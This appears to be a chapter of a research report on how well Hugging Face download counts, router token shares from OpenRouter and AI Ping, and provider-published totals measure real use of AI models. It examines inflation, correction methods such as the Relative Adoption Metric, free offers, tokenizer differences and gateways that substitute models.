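Outside researchers can't check the requests behind these totals. According to Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics*, the download figures Hugging Face gives publishers can count the same user many times. Organisations on the Enterprise Plus plan can pay extra for a log of every request for their own models. The log separates GET from HEAD requests and includes an anonymous code for each user or IP address.

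### Deliberate inflation

Because the hub ranks models partly by popularity, people have a reason to fake it. The security company HiddenLayer found a likely case on 7 May 2026. A repository named Open-OSS/privacy-filter imitated an OpenAI release. Its instructions were to run a file that installed password-stealing malware on Windows computers. The repository reached first place on the hub's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in less than 18 hours. HiddenLayer's researchers judged these numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated" (*Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"*, 2026).

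HiddenLayer's evidence of inflation is stronger for the likes than for the downloads. Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names that followed one of two patterns, one of which was a first name and surname followed by three digits. HiddenLayer doesn't explain how the attackers might have inflated the downloads or how many were genuine. Under the hub's published rule for counting downloads, about four requests per second for a query file would be enough to produce the reported count. Hugging Face confirmed that the repository broke its terms of service and removed it, but HiddenLayer reports no finding by Hugging Face about the download count.

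After an audio model from MIT showed 758 million downloads in a month, llama-anon asked in *Report* whether the counter was faulty. It's impossible to tell from the number alone whether the cause was a fault, a deliberate attempt to raise the count or a widely used program that keeps requesting the model.

The fake OpenAI release would barely affect a survey of the whole hub. Its 244,000 downloads amount to less than 0.01% of the roughly 2.8 billion monthly downloads that Friedman's figures imply for the 3,000 most downloaded models. But in a survey of a rare trait, such as hidden malware, one repository with a faked count could account for most of the download-weighted prevalence.

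## Can download counts be corrected to reflect use?

Researchers can remove some repeated and automated requests from download counts, but they can't add use that the hub never recorded. Longpre and colleagues have published one set of corrections, and Lambert and Brand have published another. These corrections change what a download-weighted survey measures, and some also remove real use.

### One download per user per day

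Longpre and colleagues had Hugging Face's internal logs, so they could limit each user to one download of a model per day. In a revised version of their paper, they argue that this limit removes many automated requests but keeps repeated activity across days, which is often the best available sign of continuing use.

Suppose again that a test suite loads model A 200 times a day, while a company downloads model B once and answers a million questions a day from its own copy. If all the test machines count as one user, the rule cuts A's downloads over 30 days from 6,000 to 30. B still has one download, so A's share of the pair's downloads falls only from 99.98% to 97%, although B answers nearly all the questions. If the hub instead treats each temporary machine as a new user, A's count doesn't fall.

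The rule also hides real differences in scale. A company that loads a model onto 100 servers every day from one account adds as much to the count as a student who loads it once a day on a laptop. The corrected count therefore measures how many people or organisations fetch a model, and on how many days, but not how much they use it.

The logs cover June 2020 to August 2025, but only for models that were still public when the researchers collected the data. Models that developers had deleted by then have no download history, even for years when they were popular.

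Outside researchers can't apply the paper's limit of one download per user per day, because the public counts don't identify users. They can apply its age limit, because the dataset that Longpre and colleagues released has one file of all downloads and another of downloads within a year of a model's creation. The dataset has weekly downloads only from February 2025 onwards.

The paper says that its public dashboard gives "slightly different results" for this reason, but the differences may be large. The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* reproduces a table from the project that covers 2025 downloads of models less than a year old. Its rows add up to about 6.1 billion downloads, almost three times the paper's total for more than five years. Chinese models have 44.2% of the downloads in that table, compared with 17.1% in the paper. Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025) cite the public dashboard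 for a similar figure, over 45%. The paper's 17.1% covers models created in the year to August 2025, so the difference in dates may explain part of the gap. Even so, a researcher shouldn't mix shares from the paper with shares from the dashboard.

The paper's own totals don't agree either. It reports 2.2 billion downloads for the 851,000 models it analyses, but only 1.7 billion for the whole hub, which includes those models. The two figures must come from different dates or methods. The 2.2 billion figure is the better one to cite, because the paper gives it for the models in the analysis.

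### The one-year window

Limiting each user to one download a day doesn't remove the daily downloads by software that keeps loading the same old model. Longpre and colleagues therefore add a Rolling Window Filter, which counts a download only if the model was created within the previous year. They argue that a better or more efficient model usually appears well within that time.

The window gives every older model a weight of zero, so it would exclude the popular embedding model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 even if thousands of companies ran their search tools on it. Records of requests to hosted models show that some customers keep using old versions after newer ones appear.

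Whether the window makes a survey more accurate depends on how many downloads of old models involve real use. Take an invented set of 1,000 downloads:

| | Models under a year old | Older models |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads with real use | 400 | 250 |
| Automated downloads without real use | 50 | 300 |
| Share of downloads going to models with the trait | 30% | 80% |

Among the 650 downloads that involve real use, the prevalence of the trait is 49%. The raw count gives 57.5%, about 8 points too high. The window gives 30%, 19 points too low, because it removes 250 real downloads along with the 300 automated ones. With these numbers, the window would be more accurate than the raw count only if real use accounted for less than about 28% of the older models' downloads. Nobody has measured that share on Hugging Face.

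A survey that uses the window is therefore safest when its target population is downloads of recent models. Excluding old models causes no error if the question is, for example, which new releases people are trying, because that question is only about recent models.

The window also depends on the creation date that the hub records, which can be wrong. In Laufer and colleagues' data, all models from before 2 March 2022 carry that date as a placeholder. Hugging Face was already distributing BERT, an early language model from Google, in 2019, so a window based on its real age would have closed by the end of 2020. But bert-base-uncased has 2.9% of all filtered downloads since June 2020, level with the most downloaded model. The most likely explanation is that the filter uses the placeholder date and so keeps BERT's downloads until March 2023.

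If so, every model from before March 2022 drops out of the filtered data at the same time, which could exaggerate the decline of early models in 2023. It probably doesn't account for the whole decline, because Longpre and colleagues report the same broad pattern, with concentration falling and then rising again in 2025, when they remove the window or shorten it to six months. Without the window, older models such as BERT keep a much larger share in later years.

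The recorded date can also make an old model look new, because anyone who re-uploads or converts the model creates an upload with a new date. Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, came out in 2022. But the paper's ranking of models created between August 2024 and August 2025 includes two uploads that must be newer copies, stable-diffusion-v1-5 in second place with 2.4% of downloads and stable-diffusion-v1-5-archive in fifth with 1.1%.

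The window also doesn't remove automated downloads of recent uploads. Repositories called "fav_models", "misc" and "dependencies" remain in the filtered all-time top ten. Their names suggest that they hold files that other programs fetch, although names alone can't prove this. Together they have 2.6% of filtered downloads, more than the 2.3% for all models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. A survey that uses these counts would weight the licence on "misc" more heavily than the licence on most well-known language models.

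### Crediting the base model

Longpre and colleagues credit downloads to base models using a procedure they call Recursive Model Attribution. They start with the downloaded model, look up the parent named in its documentation or in their annotators' records, then look up that model's parent, and so on. If a model lists several parents, they follow the first. They stop when they reach a model that has no known parent or whose parent is no longer public, and credit the downloads to that model's developer and country.

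Suppose a company trains model X, a university fine-tunes it to make Y, and a volunteer compresses Y to make Z. X has 10 downloads, Y has 90 and Z has 900. Counting by repository gives the volunteer 90% of the weight, while crediting all downloads to the base model gives the company 100%. But if the university forgets to tag X as Y's parent, Z can be traced back only to Y, and 99% of the weight moves from the company to the university.

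Following only the first parent creates a similar problem for merged models. If someone merges an American model with a Chinese one, all the merged model's downloads are credited to the country of whichever parent is listed first. The effect on overall results should be small, since merged models drew only 1.3% of 2025 downloads among the heavily downloaded models that annotators labelled. Missing parents are probably a larger problem, because the derivation graph, according to the paper, covers only those 2,875 labelled models, which have about half of all downloads.

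Tracing a model's parents back to the original works for inherited traits such as country of origin. For a trait that fine-tuning can change, the tracing should stop at the most recent model where the trait could have changed. If the university's fine-tuning stopped Y from refusing dangerous requests, and compression preserved that behaviour, Z's 900 downloads should be credited to Y. Crediting them to X would reduce the estimated prevalence of models that don't refuse from 99% to zero.

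The researcher must also check whether a label describes the whole model or only the latest change to it. Longpre and colleagues told annotators to consider only the data used to make a derivative. A fine-tune of BERT whose documentation mentions no new data gets the label "not disclosed", even though BERT's own training data are public.

This rule affects the paper's figures for models with available training data, which fell from 79.3% of downloads to 39.8% in 2025. By then, quantized models had grown from almost nothing to 12.2% of downloads. Making a quantized copy may need no new training data, so whoever documents it has little reason to mention any. If annotators had given every quantized model the label of its base model, the 2025 figure could have been up to 12.2 points higher, or 52%. Some of the fall in transparency may reflect the growing popularity of quantized models. The rest,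 at least 27.3 points, would need another explanation, although fine-tunes raise the same problem.

### Removing spikes from a chosen list

Lambert and Brand avoid many of these difficulties by choosing their models in advance. They include only prominent language models released since ChatGPT, so uploads such as "misc" never enter the data. But the result depends on which models they consider prominent, and their list keeps growing. Lambert's *Relative Adoption Metric (RAM)* (2026) put it at just over 1,100 models in January 2026, and by August Interconnects' *Introducing our Artifacts Hub and Adoption Dashboard* described it as a "core few thousand" language models. The list is public, so anyone who reuses the figures can record which version they come from.

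Hugging Face gave Lambert and Brand historical downloads for six leading organisations, from November 2023 to 10 July 2025. To reduce unexplained jumps in these data, they looked for outliers using the interquartile range, which is the distance between the lower quartile (the value a quarter of the days fall below) and the upper quartile (the value three-quarters fall below). Such a rule usually counts a day as an outlier if its downloads exceed the upper quartile by more than a chosen multiple of that range. Lambert and Brand chose a multiple of 2.5.

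Suppose the lower and upper quartiles of a model's daily downloads are 1,000 and 1,400. The interquartile range is 400, so the limit is 1,400 + 2.5 × 400 = 2,400. A day with 50,000 downloads would exceed the limit whether a faulty program caused them or 50,000 people tried the model on its release day.

The rule does not detect steady automated traffic. If a test suite adds 800 downloads every day, the quartiles rise to 1,800 and 2,200, and the limit rises to 3,200. Ordinary days still fall below the limit, although tests now account for at least a third of the model's downloads on most days. The rule therefore helps with sudden faults but does little about the routine testing that inflates the counts of small models.

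Lambert and Brand stop filtering in August 2025, when they switch to their own daily records. From then on, they calculate each month's new downloads from the unfiltered public counts and add them to the filtered total. This avoids a sudden break in the cumulative line, but it can change the slope. If people downloaded the models 100 million times every month and the filter removed 20 million of those, the series would grow by 80 million a month before the switch and by 100 million afterwards, which would look like a 25% increase in demand.

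The switch happened around the time Chinese models overtook American ones in downloads, which Lambert and Brand date to late July 2025. If the filter removed more downloads from one country's models than from the other's, the date of the crossover would change. Only a very uneven filter could explain the lead of more than 400 million downloads that Chinese models had by March 2026.

The paper's totals also conflict. The methods section gives "over 3 billion" downloads for the study period, while the results give 2.04 billion by March 2026. The smaller figure is the one to use with the paper's regional shares, since the totals for China, the United States and Europe add up to it. The paper doesn't explain the difference. If the spike filter caused the difference, it removed nearly a billion downloads, all from before August 2025. That would make the change in slope far more serious, because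 the filtered total was only 339 million in March 2025.

### The Relative Adoption Metric

Small models get so many downloads that a successful large model can look unpopular beside them. Lambert and Brand's Relative Adoption Metric (RAM) compares each model with others of similar size at the same age:

RAM(m, t) = D(m, t) / C(b, t)

D is the number of downloads that model m has t days after release. C is the tenth-highest number at the same age among leading models in m's size class, b. A score of 1 means that the model has as many downloads as the tenth-placed model in its class had at that age. The seven size classes range from under 1 billion parameters to 250 billion or more, and the score is calculated at seven ages between 7 and 365 days.

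Qwen3.5-4B, a model from Alibaba with about 4 billion parameters, had roughly 166,000 downloads after seven days. The tenth-highest figure for models with 1 to 5 billion parameters was about 24,000. Dividing one by the other gives roughly 7. Lambert and Brand report these scores for its first two months:

| Days after release | Downloads of Qwen3.5-4B | Tenth-highest in its class | RAM |
|---|---|---|---|
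| 7 | 166,000 | 24,000 | 6.97 |
| 14 | 751,000 | 84,000 | 8.93 |
| 30 | 2.4 million | 500,000 | 4.80 |
| 60 | 6.3 million | 1.5 million | 4.09 |

The model's downloads grew 38-fold between day 7 and day 60, but its score fell because the tenth-highest figure grew even faster.

Lambert and Brand use the tenth-highest count because a few very popular models would distort an average. In the same size class, Lambert found that one model with 50.5 million downloads after 30 days raised the average of the top ten to 5.51 million, while the median was 0.57 million.

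RAM is useful for judging whether a release is doing well for its size, but it can't serve as a weight in a survey that covers several sizes, because the number of downloads that one point represents depends on the size class. After 60 days, Qwen3.5-4B had 6.3 million downloads and a RAM score of 4.09, while the larger Qwen3.5-122B had 3.2 million downloads and a score of 6.71. One point therefore represents about 1.5 million downloads in the smaller model's class and about 480,000 in the larger one's. Weighting by RAM would give the smaller model 38% of the pair's combined weight, although it has 66% of their downloads.

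Within one size class and at one age, RAM weights give the same prevalence as download weights because the formula divides every model's downloads by the same number. Weighting by RAM therefore adds nothing in the cases where RAM is valid, and it distorts results that combine size classes or ages.

Dividing by size class also removes information needed to survey downloads. According to Lambert, models with 1 to 9 billion parameters had more than 1.4 billion of the roughly 2 billion downloads he tracked in January 2026. But the typical top-ten model in that range had only about four times as many downloads as its counterpart above 100 billion parameters. Small models dominate partly because developers release so many of them. RAM doesn't capture this because it compares individual models, not total demand for each size.

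RAM doesn't reliably remove automated downloads either. If automated tests inflate the download counts of every model in a size class by the same proportion, the inflation cancels when one count is divided by another. But if developers choose one model as a standard test case, its score rises even though nobody is using it more.

The comparison by age may also inflate new models' scores. The downloads Lambert and Brand track grew sixfold in the year to March 2026, so a new model enters a much busier hub than a model released in 2023 did. Lambert and Brand update the reference figures every quarter, but this reduces the problem only as newer models enter the comparison group.

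A RAM score also needs a date and the version of the formula used. Lambert's original formula divided a model's downloads by the median for the ten most downloaded models in its class. Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 3 after seven days under that formula, but Lambert and Brand's later formula gives it 1.47 for the same 90,000 downloads. Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 3 went from an apparent failure to a success, scoring 0.49 after 30 days in the original version and 1.76 in the later one. Its download figure also rose, from 335,000 to 1.1 million, probably because Lambert and Brand now add together official versions in different file formats.

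### Comparing corrected counts with use

The best test of any correction would be to compare the corrected counts with independent records of use. Lambert and Brand say all the usage data they have found correlate strongly with downloads and show the same trends. That supports using downloads to follow broad changes, but it doesn't show that the counts are accurate enough to weight individual models.

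Their own report contains a large exception, MiMo-V2-Flash, a 309-billion-parameter model that Xiaomi released in December 2025. By January 2026 it had 27.2% of the tokens that OpenRouter recorded for its leading open-weight models, with no comparable rise in Hugging Face downloads. Limiting repeated downloads, removing spikes or adjusting for size wouldn't have revealed this usage.

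## What do token shares from routers measure?

Token shares can reveal use that download counts miss, as they did for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash. But they measure the amount of text, not the number of users, so a few users can give a model a large share by sending long documents, running software agents for hours or taking up a free offer.

### What OpenRouter logs

A customer's program sends OpenRouter a prompt and the name of a model. OpenRouter forwards the prompt to a company that hosts the model, and tries another host if the first returns an error. The host reports how many tokens it processed, and OpenRouter deducts the cost from the customer's credit. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, OpenRouter keeps the text of prompts and answers only if the customer agrees, in return for a 1% discount.

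Aubakirova and colleagues analysed records of more than 100 trillion tokens, concentrating on 3 November 2024 to 30 November 2025. They had no access to the text. The records showed the model, the host, the token counts, how fast the host answered, whether the customer cancelled the request and whether the model called a tool, such as a web search. The router has since grown so much that by the start of December 2026 a single DeepSeek model was processing 100 trillion tokens a week through it, according to DonanımHaber's *Yapay zekâ pazarında Çin rüzgarı sürüyor*.

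The study inferred what people used the models for from labels that OpenRouter attached to about 0.25% of prompts. A Google classifier read up to the first 1,000 characters of each of these prompts and assigned it to categories such as programming or role-play. OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them* gives a rule of thumb of about four characters of English per token, so the classifier read up to roughly 250 tokens. Programming prompts often exceeded 20,000 tokens, and those prompts' labels depended on about 1% of the text.

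OpenRouter labels prompts only from customers who opt in, and people with confidential or embarrassing prompts have a good reason not to. This is a bigger concern than the size of the sample, which is large enough because 0.25% of a billion prompts is still 2.5 million. The labels also start only in May 2025, so they don't cover earlier use.

The study assigned each request to a region by the account's billing address. If a company in California runs a chat app for people in India, all use of the app counts as North American.

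The paper calls OpenRouter a "representative lens" on large-scale use because of its global reach and diversity. But its limitations section describes a partial view that leaves out business use, locally hosted models and companies' internal systems. The paper also notes that people often run small open-weight models themselves, so total use of small models could be growing even while their share on OpenRouter falls. These caveats are a better guide than the earlier claim, because a large and varied dataset can still be unrepresentative. Three of the five authors work for OpenRouter and the other two for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

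Even within the study, the method of averaging matters. Chinese open-weight models were about as popular as those from elsewhere by average weekly share. But the paper also lists total tokens for the ten largest developers of open-weight models, and the five Chinese developers had 23.3 trillion while the other five had 10.5 trillion. A likely explanation is that averaging weekly shares gives a quiet week in 2024 as much weight as a busy one in late 2025, when Chinese models were more popular, while the total gives every token the same weight.

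### Tokens, requests, users and spending

OpenRouter ranks individual models by tokens, but its Market Share chart shows each model developer's share of requests. OpenRouter warns beside the charts that neither measures users or spending. In December 2025, the Market Share chart showed shares of tokens instead, according to an older copy of OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings*. Anyone who combines figures from the two versions could mistake the change of unit for a change in use.

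Tokens and requests differ so much partly because of repeated input. Most language models keep no memory between requests, so a program has to resend the whole conversation each time, as Lin, Wan and colleagues explain in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026).

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a program. The first request contains 20,000 tokens of code. At each step the model writes 500 tokens and the agent's tools return another 1,500, so every request is 2,000 tokens longer than the one before. After n steps, the router has counted this many tokens:

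T(n) = 20,000n + 2,000 × n(n − 1)/2 + 500n

The first two terms are input and the last is output. A session of 100 steps adds 11.95 million tokens to the router's count, although it contains only about 220,000 tokens of distinct text. A session of 200 steps adds 43.9 million, nearly four times as many.

On the same day, 1,000 people each ask a chat model one short question, and each question and answer together take 800 tokens. The agent's model costs 10 cents per million tokens, and the chat model costs $5.

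| | Agent session | 1,000 short chats | Share of the agent's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 11,950,000 | 800,000 | 93.7% |
| Requests | 100 | 1,000 | 9.1% |
| Users | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Spending | $1.20 | $4.00 | 23% |

Hosts often store repeated text in a cache and charge less for it. This lowers spending but not the token count, because cached tokens are still part of the input.

OpenRouter's published figures show similar gaps. In the week of 19–25 October 2026, a free version of MiniMax M3.1 Flash, from the Chinese company MiniMax, processed 13.7 trillion of the router's 188 trillion tokens, according to Global Times' *DeepSeek’s V4.1-Flash-1017 model tops global weekly usage rankings*. That is 7.3% of the tokens, but OpenRouter's figures show that all of MiniMax's models combined received only 2.0% of that week's requests. The average request to a MiniMax model must therefore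 have used more than three times as many tokens as the router's average.

Google has the opposite pattern. It had 17.8% of requests in the week of 5–11 October, according to The Dong-Ilbo's *Chinese AI firms challenge U.S. rivals on price* (2026). Two weeks later, none of its models ranked in the top ten by tokens. Google's customers may send shorter requests, or spread them over more models.

News reports about the competition between China and the United States variously count requests and tokens. For 5–11 October, The Dong-A Ilbo reported that Chinese models received about 48% of requests and that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together received 40.3%. For the same week, Global Times' *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* reported 86.74 trillion tokens for Chinese models and 18.97 trillion for American ones, a ratio of more than four to one.

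The change of unit may not explain the whole gap, because the two token figures add up to only 106 trillion of the week's 172 trillion. They probably cover only the nine models that OpenRouter names on its chart. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) gives a similar total for November and attributes it to the Chinese models among the top nine. If the October figures are also limited to the top nine, Chinese models had between 50% and 89% of all tokens, depending on who developed the rest. Global Times also describes the 172 trillion as the number of tokens that AI models processed worldwide, but it is the total for one router.

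Spending can differ from tokens by an even larger factor. Aubakirova and colleagues report that customers paid an average of $1.96 per million tokens for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and $0.147 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, after discounts for cached text. Claude processed about 1.5 times as many tokens, so customers spent about 21 times as much on it. Weighting a survey by spending instead of tokens would therefore give closed, expensive models far more influence.

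Spending per token also changes over time. The research firm Sacra estimates in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* that OpenRouter's income per token has fallen by about 60% as customers have moved to cheaper models. Token counts can therefore rise much faster than spending.

The OpenRouter study confuses these units in places. It says that Asia's share rose from about 13% to 31%, but calls this a share of spending in one section and of "total token demand" in another. The chart behind the figure is labelled as spending, so that is the safer reading. The study also says that Anthropic had more than 60% of programming-related spending for most of the period, but the chart it refers to is titled as a share of requests. That chart leaves out xAI, the developer of Grok, because xAI gave its model away for a time. There would be little reason to leave xAI out if the chart showed spending,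 since free use adds nothing to spending.

### Counting tokens across models

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer. Customers may never see this text, but Aubakirova and colleagues count it as output. Suppose two models each give a 200-token answer to a 100-token question, and one of them first writes 1,800 tokens of reasoning. The router records 2,100 tokens for that model and 300 for the other, so the reasoning model gets seven times as much weight for the same service.

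The effect is much smaller for long prompts. By late 2025, the average request on OpenRouter had more than 6,000 tokens of input and about 400 of output. With 6,000 tokens of input, the same reasoning tokens would raise the total from 6,200 to 8,000, or by 29%. These averages also imply that about 94% of the tokens on OpenRouter were input and only 6% were output.

The study reports that reasoning models handled more than half of all tokens by late 2025. That share includes everything those models read and wrote, not just their reasoning. Their share of requests could have been lower, because reasoning adds tokens to each request and people tend to give these models longer tasks.

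Token shares also depend on tokenizers, the programs that divide text into tokens. OpenRouter takes its counts from each provider's own tokenizer and cautions that a token from one provider isn't directly comparable with a token from another. If customers send the same documents to two models, and the first divides each document into 1,000 tokens while the second divides it into 1,300, the second gets 57% of their combined input tokens. A researcher could correct for this by running the same sample of text through each tokenizer. The sample would need a realistic mix of languages and computer code, because the difference between two tokenizers can vary with the kind of text.

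The token count can vary even when the model has the same name. Lin and colleagues sent the same questions to GPT-4o through OpenAI and through ten gateways, services that, like routers, resell access to many models. OpenAI reported about 201,000 output tokens, and one gateway reported 365,000. The gateway's answers may have been longer, or it may have been running a different model.

### Whose use does OpenRouter record?

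A router is most useful to developers who want to compare models and switch between them. They are likely to care more about price than a company under contract with one provider does. *Le tsunami des IA chinoises en graphiques*, Journal du Net's analysis of OpenRouter data from September 2025 to August 2026, notes that many companies buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or a cloud service. OpenAI was not the most used model developer on OpenRouter in any month of that period, which the article attributes to customers using OpenAI's own service. Programmers with a flat-rate subscription to a coding tool also have little reason to buy tokens through a router.

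Aubakirova and colleagues conclude that price has little effect on demand. They compared models and found that a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5–0.7% more use. But cheaper models are often weaker, which would hide much of the effect of price. Measuring price sensitivity would require observing how customers respond when the price of the same model changes.

Role-play was unusually common on OpenRouter in 2025, at about 52% of open-weight tokens. Role-play, casual chat and other entertainment often made up more than two-thirds of DeepSeek's use, while programming and technology made up more than 80% of Claude's. The study suggests that people choose open-weight models for role-play partly because these models often have looser content filters.

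If a router's mix of uses differs from the target population's, weighting by its token shares can bias a survey of how often models refuse requests. Suppose models that rarely refuse handle 60% of role-play tokens and 10% of all other tokens. If role-play makes up 40% of the router's tokens, these models handle 30% of its total. If role-play makes up only 10% of the target population's tokens, they handle 15% of that total, so the router's figure is twice the correct one.

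A few applications can also account for a lot of use. In a ranking from January 2026, OpenRouter listed the coding agent Kilo Code first with 50.3 billion tokens and Janitor AI, a site for chatting with fictional characters, second with 43.2 billion. The list includes only applications that agree to public tracking, so larger ones may be missing. When a large application changes its default model, thousands of people can switch models without choosing to.

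### Free offers

Free offers can affect the rankings. Much of the use of Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash on OpenRouter was free, and in early 2026 OpenRouter listed the free version as its fourth most used model, with 1.87 trillion tokens in a month. In a survey weighted by tokens, this would count as strong demand for the model, although many of these users might not have chosen it if they had to pay.

xAI was the most used developer on OpenRouter from September to November 2025, and later dropped out of the top five, according to Journal du Net. It was giving away access to Grok for part of that time. Low prices and interest in its coding model also helped, so the free offer can't take all the credit. The offer probably changed what people used Grok for, too. Programming often made up more than 80% of xAI's tokens until late November, when free access through consumer apps seems to have brought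 in many people who weren't developers.

The free version of MiniMax M3.1 Flash reached third place in the week of the model's release, with an average of almost 2 trillion tokens a day. By about 26 October it had left the daily top ten, so it had fewer than 625 billion tokens that day, while the paid version had 678 billion. The free offer may have ended by then, in which case most of the use disappeared with it.

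A single application and a free offer can also combine to raise a model's token count. Aigazine's undated report *GLM5 drives Kilo Code to process 313B tokens in single day* attributes 222 billion of those tokens to GLM-5, which its developer, Z.ai, was offering free for a few days. The report relies on screenshots, so the exact figures are uncertain.

OpenRouter limits free use by number of requests, not tokens. Customers can make 50 requests a day to free models, or 1,000 if they have bought at least 10 credits. A customer who sends 1,000 requests of 100,000 tokens each would still add 100 million tokens a day.

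Free models don't explain the whole rise of Chinese models. Journal du Net calculates that free Chinese models accounted for about 10% of OpenRouter's traffic. Chinese models had nearly two-thirds of all use in July 2026. If the 10% figure held that month, removing the free Chinese models would lower the Chinese share only to about 63%.

OpenRouter ranks free versions of models separately from paid ones, so researchers can calculate a trait's prevalence with and without the free ones. This comparison is useful, but it misses promotions in which a developer temporarily makes the ordinary version free.

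### AI Ping, a second router

Another router, the Chinese service AI Ping, gives a different picture of the use of open-weight models. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) covers requests to AI Ping from 1 October to 31 December 2025, about 89% of which came from within China. It reports relative numbers of requests, not tokens, so one step of an agent session counts the same as one short question.

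Use was highly concentrated. Among the 16 model families that the study shows, the most popular received 32.0% of requests and the top five received 87.4%. These percentages exclude requests to any other models, so they are upper limits on the families' shares of all requests. For example, if the 16 families received 80% of all requests, the top five received about 70%.

The word "family" is also misleading, because DeepSeek's models appear in more than one entry. The leading entry combines DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models, and the second is DeepSeek-V3.2, with about 25%. Together, they give DeepSeek at least 57% of the displayed requests. A survey of developers would use that total, but a survey of model versions would need the separate figures.

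Customers kept using older models after newer ones came out. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, for example, still received many requests after the company released Qwen3. One plausible reason is that companies had already tested their applications with the older model and didn't want to repeat the work. But Li and colleagues acknowledge that their study covers only a single quarter, so it can't show how quickly customers replace old versions.

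Customers of AI Ping also seem to care less about price than one might expect of router users. In 77.1% of default routing settings, they chose a host mainly for its performance. This may be because hosts charge similar prices for popular models but differ a lot in speed. This figure is weak evidence of how customers choose between models.

Li and colleagues say that their results aren't global market shares. They also disclose that several of them work for AI Ping, whose business depends on differences between hosts. Averaging the two routers' shares wouldn't give a better estimate, because the routers have different customers and report different units.

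### Which model is behind the name?

A router's records show which model the customer asked for, but they may not show which model answered. A host can compress or fine-tune a model, add a filter, rewrite prompts or send some requests to a different version. Li and colleagues therefore define a hosted service by eight things: the model version, the provider, the way programs communicate with it, how much text it accepts, its price, its speed, its reliability and the time of measurement. Under this definition, a change in any of them makes it a different service, even if the model's name stays the same.

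The audit by Lin and colleagues shows that this is a practical problem. They sent 55 questions to official services for 24 models, 12 times each, and trained classifiers to recognise each model from features of its answers, such as correctness, number of reasoning steps and formatting. They then put the same questions to models on the ten gateways, five times each, which gave 275 answers for every model on every gateway.

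The classifier recognised 97.1% of GPT-5's answers on the official service. Of the nine gateways that claimed to offer GPT-5, five had rates of at least 89%, but three others had rates of 48.0%, 34.9% and 13.1%.

These percentages need a small correction, because the classifier misses some genuine answers. Write g for the share of answers that really come from GPT-5, s for the chance that the classifier recognises a genuine answer, and f for the chance that it mistakes another model's answer for GPT-5's:

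Share recognised = g × s + (1 − g) × f

With s at 97.1% and f close to zero, the gateway with 13.1% would have served GPT-5 for about 13.5% of the questions. It is reasonable to assume f is close to zero, since the classifiers didn't label any of five unfamiliar models as a familiar one. But the estimate could still be too low, because if a gateway added hidden instructions to its prompts, GPT-5 might answer differently and the classifier might fail to recognise it.

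The audit covers one point in time and masks the gateways' names, so it can't show how common substitution is on any particular router. But it shows that a model's token share can include tokens that another model processed. A host that replaced an American model with a Chinese one would distort even a survey of models' countries of origin.

OpenRouter's public data give daily totals for each model but don't break them down by host, and DonanımHaber counts more than 40 providers for the leading DeepSeek model alone. A researcher could test each host's version for refusals but would still not know how much weight to give each one. The best option is to report the range. If the trait is present at some hosts and absent at others, and nothing is known about how they split the traffic, the model's contribution could be anything from zero to its full token share.

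Sometimes even the developer is unknown. Space Bunny Alpha was the third most used model on OpenRouter in the 30 days to late October 2026, with 46.9 trillion tokens, but OpenRouter lists its author only as "stealth". A survey of models' countries of origin would have to put those tokens in a separate "unknown" group, because leaving them out would raise the share of every country it could identify.

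## How much use do public figures miss?

The companies that run the most popular models keep their own usage records (provider telemetry), but outsiders see only the totals the companies choose to publish. Those totals suggest that OpenRouter recorded about 3% of the tokens that language models processed in mid-2026, and probably less. Outsiders can learn little from the totals about which models processed the rest.

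### What providers publish

Google says it was processing 9.7 trillion tokens a month in spring 2024 and more than 480 trillion a year later (Google, 2025). These totals cover its own products, such as its search engine, and its APIs, through which other companies' programs send requests to its models. In October 2025, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the monthly total had reached 1,300 trillion over the summer (quoted in Thompson, 2026). In *I/O 2026*, Pichai (2026) reported that it was more than 3,200 trillion by May 2026.

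In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) reported that its API handled 6 billion tokens a minute and that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users. By the end of March 2026, it was reporting more than 15 billion tokens a minute and more than 900 million weekly users. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT every week, according to Engadget's *OpenAI Dev Day 2026* (2026). OpenAI's Japanese summary of the event, *DevDay 2026 の振り返り* (2026), gives a total of 1.2 billion users without stating a period.

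Other figures use different units. Interconnects (2025) quotes Altman's statement from February 2024 that OpenAI generated about 100 billion words a day, and Microsoft's report of 100 trillion tokens in one quarter, half of them in the quarter's last month. Google separately reported API traffic of 7 billion tokens a minute in October 2025. By July 2026 this had reached about 22 billion, according to Pichai (2026), *Q2 2026 earnings call*. The table converts all of these to monthly totals, using 30-day months.

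| Date of statement | Company and scope | Figure as published | Trillion tokens a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | OpenAI, text generated | 100 billion words a day | about 4 |
| Spring 2025 | Microsoft, cloud AI services | 50 trillion in a month | 50 |
| May 2025 | Google, products and APIs | 480 trillion a month | 480 |
| October 2025 | OpenAI, API only | 6 billion a minute | 259 |
| October 2025 | Google, API only | 7 billion a minute | 302 |
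| October 2025 | Google, all services | 1.3 quadrillion a month | 1,300 |
| March 2026 | OpenAI, API only | 15 billion a minute | 648 |
| May 2026 | Google, API only | 19 billion a minute | 821 |
| May 2026 | Google, all services | 3.2 quadrillion a month | 3,200 |
| July 2026 | Google, API only | 22 billion a minute | 950 |

Google's APIs therefore handled about a quarter of its tokens in May 2026. Most of the rest presumably came from Search, the Gemini app and Google's other products, but the company doesn't give a breakdown.

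### Why the totals make poor weights

A weighted survey needs a figure for each model, but these totals cover whole companies. Google's 3.2 quadrillion combines every version of Gemini it was running, and Interconnects notes that Google's totals include text, images, audio and video. If one version refuses a type of request and another doesn't, the total can't show how often users get a refusal. The total is more useful for a trait that all of Google's models share, such as the developer's country.

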